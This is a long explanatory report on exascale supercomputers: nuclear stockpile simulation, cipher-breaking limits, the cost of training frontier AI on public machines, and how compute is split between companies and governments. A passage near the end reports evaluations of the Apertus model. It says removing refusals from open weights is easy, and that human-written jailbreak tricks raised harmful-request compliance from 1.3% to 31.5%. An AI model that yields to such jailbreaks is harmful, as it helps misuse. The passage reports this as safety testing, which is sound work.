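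In Nextgov's *Lawrence Livermore’s El Capitan supercomputer is officially fastest in the world* (2024), Rob Neely, who directs Livermore's simulation programme, says that ensembles which could take weeks or months on the older systems take hours or days on El Capitan. Gizmodo's *The World Has a New Most Powerful Supercomputer* reports that the laboratory rates El Capitan at more than 20 times the power of its predecessor, Sierra. At that ratio, Sierra could have completed eight or nine high-resolution problems a day, so a study of 1,000 would have taken it about four months, compared with six days on El Capitan. Neely's claim is therefore plausible for large ensembles, although cutting months to hours would need more than a 20-fold gain.

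The extra capacity also lets designers simulate more realistic cases. Neely lists manufacturing imperfections, environmental conditions and "abnormal and hostile environments" in Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). Abnormal environments are accidents such as fires and crashes, and hostile ones include the effects of enemy defences.

El Capitan did unclassified research at first, including the tsunami work described above, and moved to a classified network at the end of March 2025. Within months, LLNL had used it for the annual assessment, completing ensembles at medium resolution and several finer simulations. Official classified production began that September.

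### Did stewardship need an exascale machine?

The laboratories had assessed the stockpile every year for nearly three decades before El Capitan arrived. The programme's first major machine ran at about one teraflop/s, and El Capitan's HPL score is 1.8 million times that. In 2009, when the fastest weapons computer reached about one petaflop/s, JASON concluded that the laboratories could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence in them. Its recent finding on plutonium supports the same conclusion. Sceptics conclude that the laboratories could maintain the stockpile by inspecting warheads, replacing old parts with faithful copies and using modest computers.

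*Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and Computing Team*, a Service to America Medals citation for the official who led the El Capitan project, describes most earlier systems as too rudimentary to model the processes needed for a full assessment. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratories' own record, since LLNL (2026) calls stewardship "a great success" whose tools were sufficient to extend the lives of Cold War weapons with confidence.

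LLNL's better argument is that the task has changed. It expects ageing and changes in materials and manufacturing to require new production in the coming decade. Every departure from a tested design makes the old test data less informative, so designers must rely more on simulation. They also have less personal experience. Hill (2025), in *Scaling El Capitan*, lists a workforce new to the field among the programme's challenges, and about 70% of LLNL's staff have worked there for less than ten years.

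This argument is strong for the W87-1 but much weaker for warheads that stay close to a tested design. The United States' need for computing therefore depends partly on its decision to make new warheads, and faster computers make that decision easier to defend. So far, the public evidence of El Capitan's benefits shows faster and more detailed simulations, but no assessment that changed because of them.

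### Mission, Vision and Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) has ordered two machines that combine simulation with AI. Mission will do only classified work and replace the laboratory's Crossroads supercomputer, while Vision will serve unclassified research, according to LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory announces 2 new supercomputers* (2025). Hewlett Packard Enterprise is building both with Nvidia's Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs. LANL originally expected them to be operational in 2027. In July 2026 it said they would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, with Starlight, the first part of Mission, due in late 2026.

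Chips designed for the AI market may suit weapons codes poorly. The National Academies reported considerable uncertainty over whether processors with lower precision and limited high-speed memory would be productive for NNSA's work. Los Alamos has tried to reduce this risk by working with Nvidia on the CPUs for its Mission and Vision supercomputers. LANL's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) projects that each CPU will have more than three times the performance of a Crossroads CPU and more than four times the memory per core. It also projects that each new GPU will have over 12 times the AI performance of an older Nvidia GPU, but AI performance is a poor guide to the speed of a simulation in FP64.

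Los Alamos runs a commercial AI model for classified work. Its Venado supercomputer has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each pair a CPU with a GPU. Vox reports that in May 2025, OpenAI representatives with an armed escort brought the weights of the company's o3 model to the laboratory in locked metal cases. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without contacting its developer. By August, Venado was on a classified network with no internet connection.

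Scientists at all three weapons laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses a chatbot. LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models on the Venado supercomputer* (2025) names plutonium ageing as one area of research. The NNSA also uses AI to analyse measurements and plan experiments. Mike Lang, director of LANL's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could help find explosives less likely to go off by accident, or components that are easier to make.

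A language model can help write simulation code or interpret its output, but it does not calculate an explosion from the laws of physics. Nobody outside the laboratories can judge how much it has improved weapons research, since the results are secret. The move also cut off several open science projects on Venado, and Vox gives this as a major reason for building the new machines.

### France, Britain and China

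France also shifted from testing to simulation after its last nuclear test in January 1996. The military branch of its Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) combines supercomputers with the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux and an X-ray facility, shared with Britain, for hydrodynamic experiments. France used its last test series to try out a design concept chosen to tolerate small changes, then relied on simulation to guarantee the warheads that followed. The CEA's EXA1 computer has reached about 0.09 exaflop/s on HPL, a twentieth of El Capitan's score. France has fielded new warheads without an exascale machine, which lends some support to the sceptics, although its designers had prepared for the end of testing.

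Britain held its last nuclear test in 1991, at the American site in Nevada. Its Atomic Weapons Establishment has its own supercomputers and a large laser called Orion, and a 1958 agreement lets it exchange nuclear weapons information with the United States. Britain is developing a new warhead in parallel with the American W93. British designers probably benefit from American simulation results as well as their own, but neither government publishes what they exchange.

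China announced the end of its nuclear testing in July 1996, after about 45 tests. The China Academy of Engineering Physics designs its warheads and has published widely on the relevant physics and computing methods. China does not disclose which computers it uses for weapons work. LineShine's published applications are civilian, which does not rule out military use.

China probably runs its most sensitive calculations on separate, unlisted machines, as the United States does on classified networks. China has also conducted far fewer nuclear tests than the United States, so its designers have less data to check their codes against and would probably be less certain about a new warhead, even with an equally fast computer. More computing power could help them explore that uncertainty, but it could not replace the missing measurements.

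### Hypersonic vehicles, submarines and aircraft

Vehicles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound heat the air until its molecules break apart. Designers must therefore simulate chemistry and turbulence together. Wind tunnels can reproduce only some of the flight conditions, often for a fraction of a second. LLNL designed the warhead for the US Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, which completed a full test flight in December 2024, but the laboratory does not say how much supercomputing the work took.

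Before El Capitan began classified work, a team led by Georgia Tech used it for a very large rocket simulation. According to LLNL's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan*, the new method can handle problems orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. NNSA (2026) credits AI, high-performance computing and 3D printing with speeding up development of Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle.

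Submarine designers simulate the flow around hulls and propellers to reduce drag and noise. Aircraft designers study airflow and radar reflections. Even an exascale machine cannot simulate these flows in full detail. A rough estimate for a 100-metre hull moving at 10 metres per second gives a friction Reynolds number above 100,000, more than twice that of LineShine's largest turbulence run, which covers only a simple flow. Engineers therefore approximate the smallest eddies, and most of their calculations fit on much smaller computers.

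### Codebreaking

The US National Security Agency has bought large computers since the 1950s and does not submit them to the TOP500 list. In 2021 HPE announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to supply the agency with high-performance computing. The agency probably uses such machines to search intercepted data, run AI models and look for flaws in ciphers, but their exact workloads are secret.

Exascale computers cannot break a sound modern cipher by trying every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. At 10^18 guesses per second, trying them all would take about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A real exascale machine would be much slower, because each guess takes many operations and a cipher does not use the floating-point arithmetic that the machine's advertised speed measures. Shorter keys are much weaker. At 10^18 guesses per second,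 a machine could try every 56-bit key of DES, the US encryption standard adopted in 1977, in less than a tenth of a second.

An attacker can work out the private key in RSA, a public-key system, by splitting a large public number into its two prime factors. The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, collects a huge number of arithmetic relations and then combines them by solving a sparse system of equations. Collecting the relations is most of the work, and it divides into independent jobs, so it does not need a supercomputer's fast network.

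Two record factorisations in September 2026 relied on this kind of hardware. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 16 days later. Both are challenge numbers from RSA Security, which published its first such list in 1991, according to Scientific American. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that AI agents adapted existing open-source software for GPUs and ran it on idle machines.

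Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. At 10^18 guesses per second, trying all 74-bit keys would take about five hours. By the usual formula, a 1,024-bit RSA key is about 30 times as hard to break as RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit key about 30 billion times as hard. Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-centre GPUs. An agency attacking 1,024-bit keys would find a large fleet of these GPUs more useful than a machine built for FP64 simulation, but neither could factor a 2,048-bit key by this method.

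## Can an exascale supercomputer train a frontier AI model?

An exascale supercomputer can train a large language model, but training a frontier model would occupy the whole machine for a year or more. The largest commercial data centres could do the same work in about two weeks. Public machines have trained smaller models from start to finish. The largest run described below, which trained the Swiss model Apertus, used just over 1% of the computation assumed here for a frontier model.

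### What training demands of a machine

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and calculates how changing each parameter (weight) would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch. Training a large model takes hundreds of thousands of these steps.

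Nearly all the arithmetic in training is multiplication of large dense matrices, as in HPL, but the numbers can have far fewer bits. Each step only has to move the parameters in roughly the right direction, and later steps correct most small rounding errors. Developers therefore multiply in 16 bits or fewer, often in BF16, which covers a wider range of values than FP16 but with fewer significant digits. They keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters so that rounding does not erase tiny adjustments.

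Training a model takes far more memory than running it once finished. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum at 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient (how the error changes with that parameter), four for a 32-bit copy of the parameter, and eight for the running averages that steady its adjustments. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16 terabytes, enough to fill 250 processors with 64 GB of memory each, before storing any intermediate results.

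Programmers split such a model in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, several chips divide each layer's matrices among them and combine their results within the layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few whole layers, and portions of a batch pass from group to group as on an assembly line. Some groups sit idle while the line fills and empties. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) puts the idle time at (p − 1)/m of the working time for p groups and m portions. With 16 groups and 60 portions, the idle time is a quarter of the working time. In data parallelism, copies of this whole arrangement process different text and average their gradients at every step.

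Tensor parallelism exchanges data most often, so programmers usually keep it inside a node. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that two chips in the same JUPITER node can exchange 300 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Each chip's link to the rest of the machine carries about a sixth of that. Supercomputers have good networks for such work, but their operators rarely give one job thousands of chips for months.

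### Estimating the computation

The number of operations in a training run is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards from the error takes about four more operations per parameter, because the program must calculate both the parameter's gradient and the error to pass to the previous layer.

Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, gives 6.74 × 10^24. Much of the 7% difference probably comes from the rule leaving out attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another.

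A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those add to the arithmetic needed for training. The largest model that Vooturi and colleagues tested has 220 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion per token, so training it on a given text takes about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model.

Utilisation is the rate at which a machine performs the operations that training requires, divided by its theoretical peak rate. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares large training runs whose utilisation ranges from about 2%, on a CPU machine, to 55%, on 12,288 Nvidia A100 accelerators. Running time is the number of required operations divided by the product of peak speed and utilisation.

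### How long would a frontier run take?

LineShine's 16-bit peak is 10.9 exaflop/s. One Nvidia H100 accelerator peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, so LineShine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s. Epoch AI, a research group that uses this unit to compare data centres, forecast in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that xAI's Colossus 2, the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

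At 35% utilisation, LineShine would perform 3.8 exaflop/s and take about 1.3 × 10^8 seconds, or a little over four years, to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. Colossus 2 would take 12 days at the same utilisation. The table gives the same calculation for other machines and for a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, about the size that outside researchers usually estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

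| Machine | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | H100-equivalents | Time for 2 × 10^25 | Time for 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 10.9 | 11,000 | 60 days | 4.1 years |
| Frontier | 14.4 | 15,000 | 46 days | 3.1 years |
| Sugon 8000 | 21.2 | 21,000 | 31 days | 2.1 years |
| JUPITER | 23.3 | 24,000 | 28 days | 1.9 years |
| Aurora | 29.2 | 30,000 | 23 days | 1.6 years |
| El Capitan | 45.2 | 46,000 | 15 days | 1.0 year |
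| Colossus 2 (forecast) | 1,385 | 1,400,000 | 11 hours | 12 days |

These peaks are chip counts multiplied by each chip's rated speed. El Capitan's figure uses Dongarra's count of 11,520 nodes, with four chips per node, and AMD's rating of about 981 trillion operations per second per chip. Aurora's uses the rating of 458 trillion per GPU in *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model trained on Aurora. LineShine comes last although it leads the TOP500. The Sugon 8000 has never been near the top of that ranking but has about twice LineShine's capacity for AI training.

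A run of 5 × 10^26 operations is modest for 2026. The leading data centre of mid-2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, enough to complete more than half of such a run in three months. Colossus 2 could perform 3.8 × 10^27 operations in three months if its owner gave the whole site to one run. El Capitan would need seven and a half years to perform that many, and LineShine would need about 31.

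The assumed utilisation is higher than any published 16-bit figure for LineShine. The best is 15.7%, and at that rate the four-year run would take nine years. Some developers also train partly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which double an H100's peak speed. LineShine's processor does not support this format, so the gap is wider for those models.

### What LineShine's 1.54 exaflop/s measures

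A widely quoted figure for LineShine, 1.54 exaflops, is the speed at which Zhang and colleagues trained one model, and it is well below the machine's capacity at any precision. The Tom's Hardware headline *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* presents it as the size of the machine, although the article describes it as BF16 training performance.

The model has 6.3 billion parameters and reconstructs satellite images from heavily compressed data. On 20,480 nodes, it trained at 1.543 exaflop/s, including time spent on communication and data loading. This is 15.7% of the nodes' combined BF16 peak of 9.83 exaflop/s. The paper also reports a "peak" of 2.16 exaflop/s, which counts only the time spent on the model's own calculations. That figure is not comparable with LineShine's similar HPL score, which measures FP64 performance.

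Zhang and colleagues describe the 1.54 exaflop/s as sustained, but they ran only 20 training steps and averaged the last ten. Each step processed 252 million tokens, which by the six-times rule takes about six seconds at that speed, so the measurement covers about one minute. It shows that the whole machine can work on one model, but gives little evidence of how often a run lasting months would fail.

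Getting even this far took a lot of programming. For the 6-billion-parameter version, one step on a single node initially took 51 seconds. Better use of the small fast memory halved that time, new matrix routines cut it to under eight seconds, and improvements to communication and scheduling reduced it to five. Overheads in PyTorch, the standard AI software, had been taking up about 24% of the running time, though they matter less on GPUs.

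The paper also argues that using the full machine improves learning. Training on all the nodes reached an error level in 50 steps that training on four nodes had not reached after 5,000. But each full-machine step used 5,120 times as much data, so the full machine had processed about 50 times as much in total. The comparison shows that processing more data helps, but not that very large batches use data more efficiently.

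A second team used LineShine and the Sugon 8000 to train a different kind of model, which predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Computing the forces requires an extra round of derivatives, and the team used FP32 throughout to keep them accurate. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* reports 1.20 exaflop/s on LineShine and 1.05 on the Sugon 8000 for a version with 11.5 billion parameters. Including start-up time, which was about 24 minutes on LineShine, lowers the speeds to 1.03 and 0.76. The team fully trained only a version with 1.09 billion parameters.

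### Training runs on other public machines

The table lists runs with a known utilisation. Frontier's processors are half-GPUs, because each of its AMD accelerators works as two separate units.

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Processors | Utilisation | Extent of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test model (2023) | Frontier | 1 trillion | 3,072 | 32% | speed test |
| Apertus (2025) | Alps | 70 billion | up to 4,096 | about 33% | complete |
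| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Alps | 8 billion | 1,024 | about 27% | complete, starting from Apertus |
| Satellite-image model (2026) | LineShine | 6.3 billion | 40,960 | 15.7% | speed test |
| Materials model (2026) | LineShine | 11.5 billion | 40,960 | 24.4% (FP32) | speed test |
| Materials model (2026) | Sugon 8000 | 11.5 billion | 45,056 | 35.5% (FP32) | speed test |

Dash and colleagues were among the first to test language models at this scale on an exascale machine. They adapted software written for Nvidia chips to Frontier's AMD chips, then looked for efficient ways to split models of 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters across them. Utilisation fell from 38% to 32% as the models grew. They did not train the models to completion. Training the largest on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or about 20 years on the 3,072 half-GPUs used in the test. All of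 Frontier could do it in ten months at the same utilisation.

The language model Apertus was trained on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. Alps has close to the same 16-bit capacity as LineShine, though it is not an exascale machine in FP64. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the production run, which took about three months and used over six million GPU-hours.

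Many of the team's problems appeared only at large scale. Small control messages got stuck behind bulk data on the congested network. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, so the team moved the training text to faster flash drives. A bug in the operating system crashed nodes, and cached files filled GPU memory that the model needed. The program saved its state every 250 steps, roughly every 24 minutes at full speed, so that a crash would erase little work.

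After these repairs, each of 4,096 chips processed about 723 tokens per second. At that rate the 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days, but *Apertus* gives about 90 days as realistic for a repeat run with overheads. Utilisation would be about 21% over those 90 days, compared with 33% while the program is running smoothly. For the same reason, the times for public machines in the earlier table are probably too short.

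Argonne has a project, AuroraGPT, to develop language models for science on Aurora. Vooturi and colleagues at Intel trained their own Mula models there. They trained two of them, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a full dataset of 4 trillion tokens using 3,072 half-GPUs, about 2% of the machine. The larger model averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests, close to the 68.5% of a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI.

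The team's 220-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10^21 operations, a fifth of what the 7-billion-parameter model took, because the team stopped training it after 100 billion tokens. Efficiency stayed at about 90% in speed tests on up to 12,288 half-GPUs. Those tests used less than a tenth of Aurora, so they don't show how well the whole machine would work on one language model.

The newest work on JUPITER, *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), describes BEAST, a family of atmospheric models that also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. The JUPITER versions include models with 0.7 and 2.4 billion parameters. The machine was still in the last phase of construction, and the team could use about 5,200 of its 5,884 nodes.

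Models of this kind have few parameters compared with language models, but they can occupy a whole machine because they process enormous grids or images. Zhang and colleagues list ORBIT-2, a 10-billion-parameter climate model that trained at 4.1 exaflop/s on 65,536 half-GPUs of the type used in Frontier, more than twice the speed of their own run on LineShine. They put ORBIT-2's utilisation at about 16%, which is consistent with that speed only if each half-GPU is counted as a whole accelerator. Measured against the half-GPUs' own peak, utilisation is about 33%, twice that of the LineShine run.

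### Why AI chips are dropping FP64

The circuit area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. FP64 has 53 and BF16 has 8, so one FP64 multiplier takes up about as much space as 44 BF16 multipliers. AI companies buy most accelerators and have little use for FP64, so chipmakers have started giving that space to low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 67 trillion FP64 operations per second, the later B200 about 40 trillion, and the B300 little more than one trillion. 16-bit speed more than doubled from the H100 to the B300.

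The 16-bit peak of LineShine's LX2 processor is only four times its FP64 peak, compared with about 15 times for an H100. This explains much of why LineShine ranks first on HPL but last in the table of training times. AMD has announced the MI430X, an accelerator for supercomputers that keeps strong FP64 hardware.

Nvidia relies partly on emulation, in which software builds FP64 results from low-precision operations. The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, works much like long multiplication, which builds a large product from single-digit products.

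To multiply two matrices, the program first scales each row of the first matrix and each column of the second so that its entries share an exponent. It then cuts each entry into eight seven-bit slices, which fit into 8-bit integers. Multiplying every slice of the first matrix by every slice of the second would take 64 matrix multiplications, but 28 of these affect only digits beyond FP64's precision, so the program skips them. The chip performs the other 36 exactly, and the program shifts the results into place and adds them.

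Emulated FP64 can therefore run at no more than 1/36 of a chip's 8-bit integer speed. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its limit is 125 trillion, three times the speed of its FP64 hardware. An H100 would reach at most 55 trillion and an LX2 27 trillion, both below their FP64 speeds without emulation. A newer version of the scheme calculates with remainders and needs only about 15 multiplications, which raises these limits about 2.4-fold. Real speeds are lower because slicing and recombining the numbers also take time.

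With enough slices, the result is as accurate as ordinary FP64, and sometimes more so, because the integer multiplications involve no rounding. Accuracy falls when entries in the same row differ greatly in size. If one entry is a million times smaller than the largest, the shared exponent shifts it down by about 20 bits, so eight slices keep only about 36 of its significant bits, or 11 decimal digits. Three more slices would restore the lost bits but raise the number of multiplications from 36 to 66. The running time of an emulated calculation can therefore depend on its data, which makes it harder to predict.

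More seriously, the scheme helps only with large matrix multiplications. It suits HPL and some quantum chemistry, but most climate and fluid codes do other kinds of arithmetic. The eight slices also take up as much memory as the original matrix. Nvidia rates its Rubin GPU, which Los Alamos will use in Mission and Vision, at about 33 trillion FP64 operations per second in hardware and about 200 trillion with emulation. The lower figure applies to simulations that spend little time on matrix multiplication.

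Weak FP64 hardware matters less when memory bandwidth already limits a program's speed. The central calculation in HPCG performs about 0.2 operations per byte, and a B300's memory delivers about 8 trillion bytes per second. To keep up, the chip would need to perform 1.6 trillion FP64 operations per second, only slightly more than it can. The programs that would slow down most do a lot of FP64 arithmetic on each number they fetch but cannot express it as matrix multiplication. Laboratories would have to measure how many of their codes fall into this group, since HPL scores do not show it.

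### What public machines are good for

Scientific models suit these machines best, especially those that need more precision than language models. LineShine's peak in FP32 is about 5.5 exaflop/s, compared with 67 teraflop/s for an H100's ordinary FP32 units. By that measure, LineShine matches about 82,000 H100s instead of 11,000. The materials model described above needs FP32, and even its small version matched or came close to the best existing models on many tests. It runs about 100 times faster than the quantum-mechanical calculations it approximates, so researchers can use it for longer simulations.

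Public centres can also train mid-sized language models. Apertus used about 6% of the GPU-hours that Alps provides in a year. Lucie 7B, a French open model, used about 5% of the annual budget of the H100 section of the Jean Zay supercomputer, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Runs of this size leave room for a centre's other users, but a frontier run would displace all of them, which is a greater obstacle for a public institution than any technical one.

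These models trail commercial ones. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new 70-billion-parameter version scores 70.1% on a test of using software tools, close to the 71.6% of Meta's Llama 3.3, a 2024 model of the same size. On a test with documents of 128,000 tokens, it scores 65.9%, against 94.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller Chinese model, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The Swiss team used only openly available data and honoured website owners' requests to exclude their text, and it probably also had less computing power per parameter.

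The main advantage of Apertus is its openness. Its developers publish the training data, code, intermediate versions and finished weights, so safety researchers can trace when a behaviour appeared and which data might have caused it. Companies rarely allow outsiders to do this with their best models. Researchers can also retrain a mid-sized model with one thing changed, which would be far too expensive with a frontier model.

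Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so refusals alone are a poor measure of the risk of releasing it. Xu and colleagues therefore tested what versions of Apertus could do with the refusals removed, and gave outside evaluators access to those versions. The normal 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests in one benchmark, but with 31.5% when the requests used human-written tricks to get around its refusals. The team concludes that the main protection against misuse is the model's limited ability. That protection would weaken in a more capable model, so safety findings from Apertus may not carry over to frontier models.

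## Do governments or companies own the most computing power?

Companies own far more computing power than governments do. The six public machines in the table of training times add up to about 147,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the six machines are less than 1% of that total. As recently as 2019, the US government owned the fastest machine for AI, Frontier's predecessor Summit.

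### How companies overtook the public sector

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues traced this change in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI training and was at least 1% as fast as the leading system when it started up. They searched company announcements, TOP500 entries with many GPUs and records of notable AI models, then looked up each system's chips, owner and location by hand. They found 501 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, and 225 older ones.

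Companies' share of all the computing power in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%. The speed of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public systems 1.9-fold, so the ratio of company to public speed doubled about every two years. The speed of the leading systems overall grew 2.5-fold a year, with about half of the growth coming from more chips and half from faster ones. Summit had 27,648 accelerators in 2019. Colossus, the xAI data centre that led in March 2025, had 200,000 and was more than 50 times as fast as Summit.

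The gap between the largest government and company machines has since widened much faster than that. When El Capitan took first place on the TOP500 in late 2024, Colossus had about twice its 16-bit capacity. Colossus 2 now has about 24 times El Capitan's capacity.

The true public share is probably well below 20%. Pilz and colleagues compared their totals with chip production and sales, and estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power. They consider their sample broadly representative, but public laboratories usually publish details of their machines, whereas Google says little about its own. If the dataset already includes every public system, the true public share is only 2–4%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, leaving 29% for all other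 companies, all Chinese owners and every government.

The table compares the 2025 findings with Epoch AI's newer ones.

| Finding | Pilz and colleagues (to March 2025) | Epoch AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest site | doubles every 9 months | doubles every 7 months |
| Power needs of the largest site | double every 13 months | double every 10 months |
| Ownership | companies 80%, public sector under 20% | five US companies 71% |
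| US share | 75% | 72% |
| Chinese share | 15% | about 10% |
| Share of world AI computing in the site database | 10–20% | 44% |

The owners of these chips often rent them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and Anthropic has agreed to rent all of the original Colossus. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power but devotes about half of that to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and other kinds of AI.

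### The largest sites in 2026

Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the most power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power available to the site's computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. That is about 25 times what LineShine draws during its HPL run, and more than the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2, which SpaceX has owned since its merger with xAI, has less power but more computing capacity.

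| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,100,000 | 946 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,000,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 820,000 | 1,037 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | possibly ByteDance | 123,000 | 221 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 |
| El Capitan, California | US government | 46,000 | 29.7 |
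| LineShine, Shenzhen | public computing centre | 11,000 | 42.2 |

The computing figures for the three American data centres are forecasts that Epoch AI made in June for dates between June and November. The figure for Colossus 2 is below the earlier forecast of 1.4 million, so the frontier training run described above would take about 15 days there instead of 12. The power figures for El Capitan and LineShine are measurements of use, while those for the data centres are capacities, which a site may not fully use.

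The record sites' computing power doubles about every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. Their electrical power doubles about every ten months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year, so their computing power per watt rises by about 40% a year. Both trends cover only about two years and a handful of sites, so one delayed project could change them noticeably.

Pilz and colleagues projected that, if the trends they found continued, the leading site in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Its computing power would be about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 combined. So far, construction plans roughly match this projection. If power demand doubled every 13 months from Colossus's 300 megawatts, the leading site would need 2,400 megawatts in mid-2028. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest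 site that Epoch AI tracks, should reach about 2,263 megawatts by then.

### Estimating a data centre's size from outside

Companies rarely publish how many chips a site has. Epoch AI's analysts find candidate sites through announcements, news reports and social media, then study satellite images, building permits and sometimes drone or thermal images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns against relying only on permits and company publications. Satellite images provide an independent check on both.

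Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on and around a building indicates how much power the chips inside can use. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and estimate how much heat they can remove. When they know the number and type of chips, they can estimate power more reliably by multiplying the chip count by the server power needed per chip. To convert power to computing capacity, they also need to know which chips a site uses. Between New Carlisle and Colossus 2, for example, the site with more power has fewer H100-equivalents.

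Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The estimates for Colossus 2 and Abilene both fall within this range, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but the difference between New Carlisle and any public supercomputer is far larger than the likely error.

A worldwide total has to come from chip sales, because even the best database of sites is incomplete. Analysts use these sales to estimate how many chips of each type have reached the market, then convert the counts to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the conversion, which divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. The result doesn't account for differences in memory and networking, which can make two sites with the same total perform quite differently.

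Some of the chips in the sales figures are still in transit or awaiting installation. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, compared with about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks later that year. But chipmakers may record a sale when they deliver to a server manufacturer, well before the cloud company receives the chips.

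### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) examines a large site near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, China, that runs on Chinese chips. It estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for computing, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Analysts reached these figures by working out when each building began operating.

Builders started clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Only two later gained the cooling equipment typical of AI data centres. The analysts treated a building as operational once it looked structurally complete and the fans on its cooling towers were turning. Moving fan blades leave coloured smears in satellite images because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments.

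Building 1 met this test in June 2025, which gave the site about 19,000 H100-equivalents. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from Building 1's cooling towers but not from Building 4, where a crane was still at work. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and the estimate rose to 41,000. Building 5 had started up by mid-August, which brought the estimated total to 81,000.

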